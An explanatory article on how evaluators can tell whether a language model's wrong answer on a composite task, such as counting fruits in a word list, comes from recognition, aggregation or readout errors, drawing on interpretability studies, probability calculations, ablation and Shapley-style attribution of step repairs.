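# Telling recognition errors from aggregation errors when a model fails a composite task

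## How one wrong answer can come from different steps

Evaluators test language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, by comparing their answers with correct ones. Many test questions combine several steps. Suppose an evaluator asks a model how many words in the list "dog apple cherry bus cat grape bowl" name fruits. The model answers 2, but the correct answer is 3 (apple, cherry and grape).

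The model could have produced that 2 in at least three ways, and the evaluator would see the same output each time. It may have accepted "apple" and "cherry", rejected "grape", and then counted the two accepted words correctly. It may have accepted all three fruits but missed one when counting. Or it may have classified and counted the words correctly, represented the total as 3 somewhere inside the network, and still written 2.

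The fruit question is a composite task because its correct answer depends on two or more steps that an evaluator can describe and test separately. The ability to do one of these steps is a subskill. Recognition is deciding what each item is, here whether a word names a fruit. Aggregation is combining those decisions into one result, here a count. Readout is turning the internally computed result into the words or digits of the answer. If 1 stands for a word the model accepts and 0 for a word it rejects, the correct decisions for the seven words are 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, which add up to 3. If the model makes a recognition error and rejects "grape", the last 1 becomes a 0 and the decisions correctly add up to 2. In an aggregation error, the model gets all seven decisions right but adds them incorrectly. In a readout error, the decisions and the sum are both correct, but the model writes the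 wrong digit.

*Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) defines a composite task of T steps as functions f1 to fT applied in turn, each to the output of the one before. Some tasks are built to fit this form. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) builds 38 composite tasks by chaining simple operations, such as putting a word in capitals or taking its first letter, and the chain determines which subskills each task needs. With the fruit list, recognition and aggregation are the evaluator's description of the task, and a model may reach its answer in another way.

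Besides counting, aggregation can mean using the output of one step as the input of the next. To name the capital of the country where a landmark stands, a model has to find the country and then its capital. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, write such tasks as g(f(x)). For the landmark Taq-i Kisra, f returns Iraq, and g takes Iraq and returns Baghdad. A model can have both facts and still fail to join them. The compositionality gap is the share of cases in which a model answers every sub-question correctly but the combined question wrongly.

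A wrong answer to a multi-step question sometimes hints at which step failed. In *MicroLens*, Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) gave Gemma-3-4B-it, a small open model from Google, 97 prompts about the capital of the state or country containing a given city. The model got 55 right. In most of its errors, it stopped short of the capital, answering Florida for Tampa and Switzerland for Zurich, or repeating the city. The answer "Florida" suggests that the model had placed Tampa correctly, but it doesn't show whether the model didn't know Florida's capital or knew it and didn't use it. Only a separate question about Florida's capital could settle that.

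A bare 2 contains no such clue, so evaluators try to get a trace of the steps. *Give the Model a Finger* (Jia, Geng and colleagues, 2026) did this for nine models that take images as well as text, by giving them a tool that draws a numbered mark wherever the model chooses. On a photograph of 25 apples, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite put 24 marks on 24 different apples and answered 24. The total matches the marks, so the model made its mistake before adding them up. Grok 4.5's total matched its number of marks in only 37 per cent of runs, so in most runs something other than the marks determined the answer. Even a trace like this leaves some doubt about why an apple has no mark. The model may never have recognised it as an apple, or may have recognised it and then skipped it while working through the picture, which would be an aggregation error.

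### From a list of words to an answer

To locate the source of an error in a model, we need a rough picture of how the model gets from question to answer. A language model first splits its prompt, the text it receives, into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and revises these vectors in a series of stages called layers. Gemma-3-4B-it has 34 layers, and each of its vectors holds 2,560 numbers. Zahedi and colleagues picture the process as a grid with one column per token and one row per layer, each cell holding one token's vector after one layer. The numbers the network computes while processing an input are called its activations. They change with every prompt, while the network's weights, which were set during training, stay the same.

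Each layer has attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention heads move information between columns. A head working at one token gives a weight to that token and to every earlier one, and brings in information according to those weights. The MLP works on each column separately. Both add their results to the vector already in the column. After the last layer, the model converts the vector in the last column into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

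A column can draw only on earlier tokens. If the question comes after the fruit list, the vector for "grape" can carry the information that a grape is a fruit, but it cannot mark the word as a match, because nothing so far has mentioned fruits. In *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* (2025), Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues studied such prompts in Llama-70B, an 80-layer model from Meta. They divide list tasks into a map step that fills in what each item is, a filter step that selects the items meeting the criterion, and a reduce step that produces the answer. Map and filter together correspond to recognition, and reduce corresponds to aggregation. When the question followed the list and asked for the one matching item, the filtering depended on a small group of attention heads, mostly in the middle layers. At the end of the prompt, these "filter heads" encode the category in question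 and direct their attention to the words that fit it. When the question came first, the model mainly flagged each item as a match or a non-match while reading it. The same recognition step can therefore happen in different places, depending on whether the question comes before or after the list.

If the model answers at once, it has to do all the sorting and tallying within its layers, in one pass over the prompt. With written reasoning, also called chain of thought, it first produces intermediate text. It adds each new token to its input and runs the network again, so it can use a line such as "apple, fruit, 1; cherry, fruit, 2" when computing later tokens. Garcia (2026), in *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, interprets written reasoning in counting tasks as aggregation that the model does in text because its single pass fails to produce the result.

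However, the written steps are an uncertain record of how the model reached its answer. Zahedi and colleagues asked Gemma-3-4B-it for the capital of the country where the Sydney Opera House stands, told it to think step by step, and decoded its activations into the words they would lead the model to produce. At the question mark, "Canberra" ranked first from layer 25 on, before the model had written "Australia" or anything else. Among 44 two-fact questions that the model answered correctly, the answer ranked first somewhere in the prompt in 39 or 43 per cent of cases, depending on the decoding method, against at most 5 per cent for a plausible wrong answer. For puzzles about putting objects in order, the correct answer ranked first in 5 to 7 per cent of cases, less often than the wrong answers did, and there the model does seem to work the answer out in writing. The experiment did not test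 whether the model later used the answer it had formed early, but an evaluator who finds a mistake in the written steps still cannot assume that the mistake produced the final answer.

### What depends on the diagnosis

A model that rejects "grape" needs help with recognition, perhaps a clearer definition of the category or more training on it. A calculator would not help, since it would add up the two accepted words and return 2. It would help a model that sorts well but counts badly. *PAL* (2022), an early method in which the model writes a short program and a computer runs it, divides the work this way. One of its worked examples asks for the number of vegetables in a list that also contains chairs, tables and fridges. The program lists only the vegetables and their quantities (two potatoes, a cauliflower, a lettuce, a cabbage, two onions), and the computer adds them up to seven. The model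 still does the sorting, and the computer does not correct its sorting mistakes.

Readout errors need a different remedy. Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, gave five small open models ten copies of the word "apple", separated by spaces, and asked how often the word appears. Llama-3.2-3B answered 14. With commas between the words it answered 10, so punctuation was enough to fix the error for this model and prompt. Llama-3.2-1B answered 8 with or without commas, although a simple regression on its activations recovered the number of repeated words almost perfectly. Venkatesh traces the 8 to an MLP late in the network and argues that a model that never forms the count needs better training or a different architecture, while one that forms the count and loses it calls for a search for the interfering part. In these prompts,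 however, the count equals the length of the list, so the regression may have picked up length rather than a tally.

Locating the fault at the readout does not show how to fix it either. Garcia had Qwen3-8B count named things, such as the cats in a passage that also mentions dogs. Retraining only the output weights for the nine digits raised accuracy from 13.7 to 60.7 per cent when the model had to choose among digits. When it could write any token, the retrained model gave no correct answers. With a small adjustment to the attention weights, the model reached 83.1 per cent when it could write any token, on a mixture of counting and addition tasks.

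The diagnosis also affects how to interpret a benchmark score. A low score on counting the fruits in a list could reflect weak vocabulary rather than weak counting if many of the fruits are rare. In *OOLONG*, Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues (2025) tried to rule this out for a benchmark of questions about long collections of short texts. They chose texts that are easy to classify one at a time and discarded any that two models of moderate strength both misclassified, so that a low score would reflect trouble with the collection as a whole. Most models scored below 50 per cent on inputs of 128,000 tokens.

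Some of the lost points came from unanswered questions rather than from errors in classifying or combining. On synthetic inputs of 256,000 tokens, GPT-5.2 attempted only 32 per cent of the questions and got 52.8 per cent of those right, while GPT-5 attempted 83 per cent and got 44.5 per cent right. GPT-5.2 had a much lower total score because it left so many questions unanswered. Whether those should count against it depends on what the score is meant to show. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), a study of how far models can count, scores a reply without a readable integer as a failure, on the grounds that a model that cannot give an answer within the length limit is not counting stably. That rule is reasonable for measuring reliable performance but poor for identifying which step failed.

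Interpretability researchers, who study the internal workings of trained networks, can use the diagnosis to decide what to search for. If recognition failed on "grape", they can start with the activations at that word, which should contain a representation of the category fruit, and with the heads that match it to the question. If the model lost the tally, they can look for a counter, a quantity in the activations that rises with each accepted word. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) asked models from three families how often a letter occurs in a word. The possible answers were 1, 2 and 3, and accuracy was close to the one third expected from guessing. The early and middle layers contained information about the letters, even though the models read tokens rather than characters, so the low accuracy did not mean that this information was missing.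 Using several methods, including activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another to test what they cause, the researchers found parts in the last layers that lowered the probability of the correct answer.

### Two meanings of ablation

Researchers often test a diagnosis by taking something away, which they call ablation. They use the word for two quite different procedures. One changes the task so that it no longer requires a particular subskill, and the other disables a component of the network.

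If an evaluator prints "fruit" or "not fruit" beside each of the seven words, the model no longer has to recognize fruits and only has to count labels. This changes the task but leaves the network the same. Bertsch and colleagues use "ablation" for this kind of change when they describe their benchmark as allowing "controlled ablation of reasoning components". When they put the correct category of every text into the input, four models improved by 0.79 to 10.9 points, so most of the difficulty remained. Supplying labels is a form of step repair, which means replacing one step's output with the correct output to see whether the final answer improves.

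Sen Sharma and colleagues left the prompts unchanged but cut the filter heads off from the list by letting them attend, at the last token, only to the marker that opens the text. They tested this on questions that the intact Llama-70B had answered correctly. Accuracy at picking out the one matching item fell from 100 to 22.5 per cent, whereas disabling randomly chosen heads left it at 99.6 per cent. When they disabled the 64 heads that their search had selected for counting, accuracy on counting questions was still 89.8 per cent.

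Other researchers set a component's output to zero or to an average value. Venkatesh zeroed the MLP behind the wrong 8 in Llama-3.2-1B. The model still answered 8 for ten words but switched to 16 for twelve. *Count Me If You Can* reports that suppressing late MLPs in two much larger models improved performance on high counts.

A score that rises when the evaluator supplies labels is evidence that the model had been getting some of those labels wrong, or had used capacity on them that it needed for other steps. A score that falls when a researcher disables a set of heads is evidence that the model had been relying on those heads. If supplying labels changes the score little, recognition was probably not the main problem. The same conclusion doesn't follow when disabling heads changes the score little, as with counting in Llama-70B. Nobody had given the model the labels, and it could hardly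 have counted the right items without telling them apart, so some other part of the network must have been sorting them.

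## How far recognition errors alone explain a wrong count

Before attributing a model's wrong counts to aggregation, an evaluator needs to know how many of them recognition errors alone would produce.

Suppose a list has N words, and K of them are fruits. The hit rate h is the share of the fruits that the model accepts as fruits, and the false-alarm rate f is the share of the other words that it accepts. If the model adds correctly, its answer equals the number of accepted words, so the expected answer is Kh + (N − K)f. If its decisions on different words are also independent, the variance of the answer is Kh(1 − h) + (N − K)f(1 − f). Statisticians call this method of counting accepted items Classify and Count, and *Continuous Sweep for Binary Quantification Learning* (Kloos, Karch and colleagues, 2023) gives the same formulas for proportions.

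Suppose the list has 20 words, 8 of them fruits, and the model accepts 95 per cent of fruits and 2 per cent of other words, then adds without error. It judges 96.8 per cent of words correctly. Its expected count is 8 × 0.95 + 12 × 0.02 = 7.84, with a standard deviation of 0.78. The chance that it judges all 20 words correctly is 0.95⁸ × 0.98¹², or 52.1 per cent. The count is right slightly more often, in 57.5 per cent of lists, because a missed fruit and a wrongly accepted word sometimes cancel out. The model answers 7 in 22.9 per cent of lists and 9 in 13.4 per cent. Recognition errors alone make 42.5 per cent of its counts wrong.

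A correct total is weak evidence that the model recognised the items correctly, because misses and false alarms can cancel. In an example from *Quantifying With Only Positive Training Data* (2020), a classifier misses 170 of 1,000 positive cases, wrongly accepts 170 negative ones, and so counts exactly 1,000. Whether the errors cancel also depends on the mix of items. Kloos and colleagues imagine a classifier that correctly identifies 98 per cent of roofs with solar panels and 97 per cent of roofs without. In a town of 1,000 houses, 100 of them with panels, it finds 98 of the real ones and adds 27 false ones, for a total of 125. In a city ten times the size it gives a total of 1,250 instead of 1,000, so a larger sample does not remove the bias. Misses and false alarms balance on average only when K(1 − h) = (N − K)f. With the rates in the fruit example, that happens when fruits make up about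 29 per cent of the list. The model undercounts on average if they make up more than that, and overcounts if they make up less.

### Comparing the prediction with a model's answers

The same two rates predict how the answers should change when the evaluator alters the list:

| Words (N) | Fruits (K) | Expected count | Standard deviation | All words judged correctly | Count correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
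| 20 | 8 | 7.84 | 0.78 | 52.1% | 57.5% |
| 20 | 16 | 15.28 | 0.92 | 40.6% | 43.4% |
| 40 | 8 | 8.24 | 1.00 | 34.8% | 44.9% |
| 40 | 16 | 15.68 | 1.11 | 27.1% | 39.4% |

An evaluator can measure h and f, run many lists of each kind, and compare the share of correct counts, the average error and the spread with these figures. Accuracy alone is not enough, because a model that recognises every fruit but sometimes skips one while counting could also be right 57.5 per cent of the time. Varying N and K separately helps tell the two kinds of error apart. If the model almost never accepts a non-fruit and recognition errors alone explain its wrong counts, adding twenty words like "bus" and "bowl" should barely lower its accuracy. A model that loses track of its position in long lists would still do worse. If the model has trouble keeping a tally, accuracy should fall as K rises, even when every fruit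 is as easy to recognise as "apple".

If recognition errors alone caused the wrong counts, the answers should scatter smoothly around the expected count, with no particular numbers unusually common. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) reports that GPT-4, counting the words or characters in lists of 1 to 100 items, did much better when the answer was a common number such as 100 than when it was a rarer one such as 83. For counting words, accuracy correlated more strongly with how often the number occurs in text (0.84) than with its size (0.70). More items give more chances of a recognition error, so recognition errors alone would make 100 harder than 83. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026) looks for similar patterns by comparing accuracy on lists of 10, 12 and 14 items with accuracy on lists of 11, 13 and 15, and by recording which wrong integers each model gives. A consistent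 gap between even and odd lengths would be hard to explain by recognition errors.

In *Can We Count on LLMs?*, Ball, Chen and Herley (2024) tested GPT-4 on a counting task in which recognition was nearly trivial. They gave it random lists containing only the words "mango" and "peach", with 500 lists for each condition, and asked how often "mango" appeared. When the two words were equally likely, GPT-4 was right for 89.0 per cent of lists of 10 words, 48.2 per cent of lists of 20 and 12.4 per cent of lists of 30. If independent recognition errors, equally common for both words, were the only cause of wrong counts, GPT-4 would have to confuse the words about 1.2 per cent of the time in lists of 10, 4.6 per cent in lists of 20 and 35 per cent in lists of 30. It is hard to believe that GPT-4 misread about a third of the words in the longest lists.

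The recognition-only account also cannot explain the results for lists of 10 words. Accuracy was 89.0 per cent on the balanced lists but fell to 70.2 per cent when each word had a 70 per cent chance of being "mango". Even if every error on the balanced lists had been a missed mango, the same miss rate would have left accuracy at about 85 per cent, so no fixed pair of h and f fits both results.

Ball and colleagues also moved the question from before the list to after it, and accuracy on 20 words rose from 48.2 to 76.2 per cent. Although the words were equally easy either way, this doesn't prove that the fault lay in the counting. Sen Sharma and colleagues found that Llama-70B sorts items at a different point when the question comes last, so the new order may have helped recognition too. The calculations for GPT-4 rule out recognition errors that are independent and occur at constant rates,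 but not errors that cluster or become more common in some lists.

### Errors that come in clusters

Clustering the errors doesn't change the expected count, but it changes how often the count is right and how much it varies. Suppose h is still 0.95 and f is still 0.02, but the model rejects all eight fruits in one list out of twenty and accepts all eight in the rest. The expected count is still 7.84. The model now gets 74.5 per cent of counts right instead of 57.5, but the standard deviation rises from 0.78 to 1.81 because the count is off by about eight whenever the model rejects all the fruits. An evaluator who assumed independent errors would expect lower accuracy and less variation, and might attribute the difference to the model's adding.

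Errors can cluster when a model's earlier mistakes lead it to make more. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a dictionary that assigned a whole number to each of 100 common words. At each turn, the model received one word, looked up its value and added it to a running sum. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

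The researchers then edited the record of the model's past answers so that a chosen share of them was wrong. The larger that share, the worse the model did at turn 100. This also happened to very large models that were close to perfect with an error-free record, but not to Qwen3 models that reasoned in writing before each answer. The result is most relevant to a model that writes "fruit" or "not fruit" beside each word in turn, because one wrong label can make another more likely. It is less relevant to a model that gives its count at once, because that model has no earlier answers to read.

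*Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados, 2026) also reports data in which item errors cluster in some runs. Grok 4 Fast misjudged at least one item in 22.4 per cent of its runs, and in those runs it misjudged 117 items on average. Gemini 2.5 Flash misjudged at least one item in 13.4 per cent of its runs, and averaged 5.5 misjudged items in those runs. Some of this clustering must come from length, because the lists ranged from 2 to 2,000 items and a long list has room for more mistakes. To test whether item errors are independent, an evaluator would compare how much the number of errors varies among lists of the same length and composition.

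### Recognition alone and recognition in the list

The easiest way to measure h and f is to ask about one word at a time, but Chen and colleagues show why those rates may not carry over to a list. They tested sixteen models on eight tasks, such as counting positive film reviews, and kept only items that every model had judged correctly when asked about them one at a time. For these items h is 1 and f is 0, so the recognition-only formula predicts that every total will be right. But all the models got worse as the lists grew. Their performance dropped markedly above 200 items, and their success rates were below 20 per cent at 2,000.

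Long lists damaged recognition as well as aggregation, so we can't call all of those failures aggregation errors. In a second version of the test, Chen and colleagues had some of the cheaper and open models write a judgement for every item before giving the total. Many of the judgements were wrong, although the same models had judged the same items correctly in isolation. Above 100 items, roughly 25 to 45 per cent of failed runs had both wrong judgements and a wrong sum.

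The number of items seems to affect success more than the amount of text does. When Chen and colleagues padded each item with irrelevant sentences, more than doubling its length, success rates hardly changed. Across their data, success had a rank correlation of −0.61 with the number of items and −0.37 with total length. When they held the number of items fixed, the correlation with length almost vanished.

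In other experiments, the decline begins at different batch sizes. *Towards Cost-effective LLMs Routing with Batch Prompting* (2026) put up to 64 questions in one prompt for three Qwen3 models. Accuracy on individual questions held up for fewer than 16 news items or fewer than 8 mathematics problems, then fell sharply as the batches grew. *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs* (2026) had eight models classify 3,962 tweets in batches of 1 to 1,000, and for most models accuracy was stable up to 100 tweets. Several models improved in larger batches, possibly because seeing other tweets helped them place the boundaries between categories. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a list length that is safe for one model or task is safe for another.

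Stable accuracy doesn't guarantee a stable count, either. In *Judged in Company*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) had five small open models judge 2,000 social-media comments for harm, both alone and in random batches of 25, and repeated the test with 2,000 student answers. Reshuffling the items into new batches changed 11 to 22 per cent of decisions, while rewording the instruction or renaming the items changed at most 8.4 per cent. The models' ability to rank the items, measured against human labels, barely changed. But Gemma-4 flagged 49 per cent of comments as harmful when judging them one at a time and only 31 per cent in batches. For a list of 25 comments, that lowers the count by four or five before any adding. On star ratings of reviews, a much clearer task, new batches changed only 2.9 to 3.9 per cent of decisions. Recognising common fruits is probably closer to rating reviews, though a list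 full of doubtful cases might not be.

Suppose the model with a 95 per cent hit rate on single words accepts only 90 per cent of fruits when they appear in the list, and its false-alarm rate rises from 2 to 4 per cent. Even with perfect addition, it now gets the right count for 39.2 per cent of lists. An evaluator who had tested the words singly would expect 57.5 per cent and would wrongly attribute the difference of about 18 percentage points to aggregation.

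It is therefore better to measure recognition within the full list used for the counting task, keeping the words in the same order. The evaluator can ask for a label for every word, but the model can then count from its written labels, and its earlier labels may influence later ones. When Xie and Alanwar replaced a model's earlier verdicts with those from another batch, 7 to 23 per cent of its decisions on the target item changed. Showing the whole list but asking about only one word avoids both problems but requires one prompt per word. Even the rates measured this way are estimates of how the model recognises words when it counts, because it is still answering a different question from "how many?"

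### Difficulties in the recognition test itself

To answer "Is a grape a fruit? Answer 1 for yes and 0 for no", a model has to understand the question and follow the answer format, as well as recognize that a grape is a fruit. Developmental psychologists call such extra difficulties task demands, and they can make a child fail a test of something the child knows. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, applied the idea to 13 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters by comparing more and less demanding tests of the same ability. For example, they asked a model in words which word was likely to come next in a text, and separately measured the probability it gave to the right word.

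Models generally did better on the less demanding tests. Hu and Frank call this difference the demand gap, and it tended to be larger for smaller models. The link with size was statistically significant for three of the four abilities they tested. They also followed two abilities through the training of a single model, and the less demanding test revealed each ability earlier.

For the fruit list, a demanding recognition test makes h look too low and f too high, which hides errors in counting. Suppose a model in fact accepts 99 per cent of fruits and 0.5 per cent of other words, but an awkward question format gives measured rates of 95 and 2 per cent. If the model gets 57.5 per cent of its counts right, recognition errors seem to explain all the wrong counts. At its true rates, recognition errors alone would have left 87.3 per cent of counts right, so about 30 points of failure at another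 step have gone unnoticed. Testing words singly causes the opposite error, and the two may partly offset each other without the evaluator knowing.

Comparing the probabilities of "yes" and "no" avoids some formatting problems. It may also reveal knowledge that the model does not use when it counts. If the two kinds of test disagree, it is sensible to calculate the expected accuracy from each and claim an aggregation failure only if the observed accuracy is below both.

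### Words that people disagree about

Tomato, olive and pumpkin may not have a single correct label, unlike the words in the earlier examples. In the list "apple cherry tomato olive pumpkin bus", a cook might count two fruits and a botanist five. A model that answers 5 when the evaluator expects 2 may have recognised every fruit by the botanical definition and counted them correctly.

Psychologists have studied such cases since the 1970s. Eleanor Rosch asked 209 native English speakers to rate how typical each item was of its category, from 1 (most typical) to 7 (least typical). *Do language models learn typicality judgments from text?* (2021) uses 565 of these ratings, including 51 for fruits and 56 for vegetables. An atypical item can still clearly belong to its category, as a penguin does to birds. McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural Categories*, asked about membership directly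 and repeated the questions some weeks later. People disagreed with one another about items of middling typicality, and often changed their own answers.

Unlike random errors, a fixed disagreement also produces the same wrong count each time the model sees the same list. Suppose a model always accepts seven of the eight fruits in a list and always rejects the eighth, an olive. Its hit rate is 87.5 per cent, from which the variance formula would predict a fair amount of scatter, but the model answers 7 on every run. This steady shortfall of one looks like a counting fault, such as skipping the last item, when the cause is a single disputed word. Replacing "olive" with "apple" would distinguish the two explanations.

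The evaluator can also avoid the problem by stating the definition in the prompt ("count botanical fruits") or by leaving out words that people disagree on. Chen and colleagues' filter had a similar effect because it dropped any item that even one model judged differently from the answer key. However, h and f measured on such a filtered list are a poor guide to their values on lists that people would write themselves.

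### Why steady progress can look like a sudden jump

Evaluators usually score counts by exact match, with full marks for the right number and nothing for a near miss. This makes gradual progress in recognition look abrupt. For the list of 20 words with 8 fruits, and a model equally accurate on fruits and other words, the figures are:

| Words judged correctly | All 20 correct | Count correct |
|---|---|---|
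| 80% | 1.2% | 20.5% |
| 90% | 12.2% | 30.3% |
| 95% | 35.8% | 45.9% |
| 99% | 81.8% | 82.6% |

Accuracy on single words rises by 9 points between the second row and the last, while accuracy on counts rises by 52. At the low end, some counts are still right because errors cancel out. Errors can't cancel in a task that needs every step to be right. Sinha and colleagues calculate that a model's chance of getting every step right falls to one half after 69 steps if it is 99 per cent accurate per step, and after 693 steps if it is 99.9 per cent accurate.

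If a model gets each of L output symbols right with probability p, and errors are independent, it gets them all right with probability p to the power L, which climbs steeply as p rises when L is large. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) uses this arithmetic against the claim that large models suddenly acquire "emergent" abilities that smaller ones lack. A typical example, cited in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), is three-digit addition, where models with 6, 13 and 175 billion parameters scored 1, 8 and 80 per cent. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored the GPT-3 family's arithmetic answers by how many symbols were wrong, the jumps turned into smooth curves. They also found that more than 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities in a large collection of tasks appeared under two all-or-nothing scores.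 They admit in a footnote that the errors are not in fact independent. *Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) similarly interprets a jump among 19 models on multi-step questions as the effect of errors accumulating from step to step.

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) limits the claim by arguing that a smooth score can improve without any gain in ability. Under the Brier score, for example, where lower is better, a model that has learned nothing about the questions averages 1.5 if it always puts all its probability on one of four options, but 0.75 if it spreads its probability evenly.

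In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small networks hundreds of times on addition and counting, changing only the random starting point. At some sizes, the results on addition fell into two groups, one that could handle longer inputs than those in training and one that could not. The two groups also appeared under a continuous score, so all-or-nothing marking had not created them. A jump between two models may therefore mean only that the larger one's random starting point put it in the better group. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of score explains some reported jumps but not all.

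If one model correctly judges 90 per cent of words as they appear in the fruit list and its successor 99 per cent, better recognition alone would raise the share of correct counts from about 30 to 83 per cent, so a gain of that size needs no improvement in adding. If the older model had got only 5 per cent of its counts right, independent recognition errors at a 10 per cent rate could not explain so low a score, and some of the successor's gain would have to come from another step.

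## Correcting one step at a time and dividing the blame

A model's hit and false-alarm rates show how many wrong counts its recognition errors could produce. To find out how many they do produce, an evaluator can use step repair, correcting the recognition errors and asking the model for the count again. If correcting a step removes an error and nothing else has changed, that step contributed to the error, though other steps may have too. If the answer is still wrong after the repair, the repaired step may still have been faulty, because a fault in another step may be enough to make the answer wrong.

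In the earlier example of a list of 20 words with 8 fruits, the evaluator can repair recognition, aggregation, both or neither, and runs the same lists through all four conditions. The accuracies below are hypothetical, though 57.5 per cent matches the earlier figure for recognition errors alone.

| Condition | Source of the labels | Who counts | Correct counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither step repaired | Model | Model | 30% |
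| Recognition repaired | Gold labels | Model | 45% |
| Aggregation repaired | Model | Program | 57.5% |
| Both repaired | Gold labels | Program | 100% |

In the unrepaired condition, the model sees only the list and the question. To repair recognition, the evaluator prints the correct labels (gold labels) beside the words. To repair aggregation, the evaluator has the model write a label for every word, and a program adds them up. When both steps are repaired, the program adds up the gold labels, so the answer is correct by construction.

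The two repairs together add 70 points. Repairing recognition adds 15 points if the evaluator does it first (from 30 to 45 per cent) but 42.5 if a program already does the counting (from 57.5 to 100). Repairing aggregation adds 27.5 points if it comes first and 55 if it comes second.

The order of repairs matters because a correct count normally requires both steps to succeed. Suppose a model's labels give the right total on a share p of lists, and it independently counts correctly on a share q. Its unrepaired accuracy is pq. Repairing recognition raises this to q, a gain of q(1 − p). If a program already does the counting, the same repair raises accuracy from p to 1, a gain of 1 − p. This gain is larger because every list with repaired labels is then counted correctly. With p at 57.5 per cent and q at 45 per cent, the unrepaired accuracy would be 25.9 per cent. A real model could score somewhat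 higher, say 30 per cent, if the lists that are hard to label are also hard to count, or if some errors cancel.

### Splitting the gain

Game theorists often divide a joint gain by the Shapley value, which averages what each participant adds over all the orders in which the participants could join. Here the participants are the two repairs, and there are two orders:

- recognition: (15 + 42.5) / 2 = 28.75 points
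- aggregation: (27.5 + 55) / 2 = 41.25 points

The shares add up to 70. They can also be calculated from what each repair adds on its own, which is 15 points for recognition and 27.5 for aggregation. The remaining 27.5 points, which match the aggregation figure by coincidence, appear only when both repairs are in place, and the Shapley value gives half of them to each step.

The equal split is a convention. An evaluator's report that recognition accounts for 41 per cent of the lost accuracy (28.75 of 70 points) is an average over the two orders of correction. Perfect recognition would raise accuracy by 15 points on its own, or by 42.5 points if the model already had a calculator, so recognition's share of the loss is 21 or 61 per cent, depending on which step is corrected first. The 41 per cent figure does not mean that 41 per cent of the wrong counts contain a recognition error.

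Epidemiologists have the same difficulty when they divide cases of a disease among its risk factors. *Partitioning the population attributable fraction for a sequential chain of effects* cites figures that attribute 41.2 per cent of chronic cough to smoking and 51.2 per cent to smoking and workplace dust together. If smoking is counted first, dust gets the remaining 10 points. Eide and Gefeller proposed averaging each factor's share over all orders, which is the Shapley rule. The number of orders grows very fast with the number of factors, so *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions* recommends averaging over at least 1,000 random orders.

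In *TIDE*, Bolya, Foley and colleagues (2020) argue against measuring repairs in sequence. They studied object detectors, programs that find and name things in images. A standard toolkit corrected one type of error after another and credited each type with the improvement that followed its correction. When Bolya and colleagues changed the order, "background" errors, where a detector reports an object that isn't there, appeared to matter much less, although the detector's output was the same. They prefer to measure every repair from the unrepaired state, because developers never get to remove all errors of one type before starting on the next.

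For the fruit list, their method gives 15 points for recognition and 27.5 for aggregation. Those are the right figures for someone choosing a single improvement to the current model. But their argument is weaker here than for object detectors, because a perfect counter already exists. A developer who attaches one starts from 57.5 per cent, and better recognition can then add up to 42.5 points. Publishing all four accuracies is more useful than publishing any one division of the 70 points.

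### Repairs that change nothing or do harm

Percentages over many lists conceal what happens on a single list. In the list "dog apple cherry bus cat grape bowl", where the correct count is 3, four combinations of errors give quite different results:

| Errors | Model's answer | Recognition repaired | Aggregation repaired | Both repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects "grape", counts "apple" twice | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
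| Rejects "grape", skips "cherry" when counting | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Rejects "grape", would skip the sixth word when counting | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Rejects "grape", accepts "bowl", skips the last word when counting | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

When the model rejects "grape" and counts "apple" twice, the errors cancel and it gives the correct answer, 3. Supplying gold labels fixes only the first error, so the answer becomes 4. When the model rejects "grape" and skips "cherry", it answers 1. Fixing either error alone raises the answer to 2, which is closer but still wrong under exact-match scoring. An evaluator who also records the distance from the correct count would detect the improvement.

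Philosophers call an outcome overdetermined if it had more than one sufficient cause. The "but-for" test used in law, by which A caused B if B would not have happened without A, fails for such outcomes. In *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl give the example of two arsonists who each drop a match in a dry forest, where either match alone would burn it all down. The forest would still have burned if either match had been missing, so by the but-for test neither match caused the fire. Halpern and Pearl therefore allow the test to be run under a changed circumstance. If the second arsonist had not dropped a match, the fire would have depended on the first match, so the first match counts as a cause, and by the same reasoning so does the second. They add further conditions to keep the change from interfering with the process that actually led to the fire.

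An evaluator applies the same idea by repairing the counting and then checking whether recognition still makes a difference. In the "grape" and "cherry" case it does, and both errors count as causes of the wrong answer. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) permits only circumstances that match what actually happened. Under that definition, the two sufficient causes form one cause together, and each is only a part of it. Each can be a cause on its own if the outcome is described in more detail, such as how intense the fire was. The counting example is similar. Correcting either error alone would change the answer from 1 but leave it wrong, so each error passes the but-for test only when the outcome is described as the answer being 1.

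The model that rejects "grape" and would have skipped the sixth word anyway resembles another of Halpern's examples. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it otherwise. Likewise, the recognition error removed "grape" before the counting error could, so recognition caused the wrong answer. The evaluator has to know which step comes first to see this, because the four answers in the table (2, 2, 2 and 3) would be the same if the counting error had removed "grape" first.

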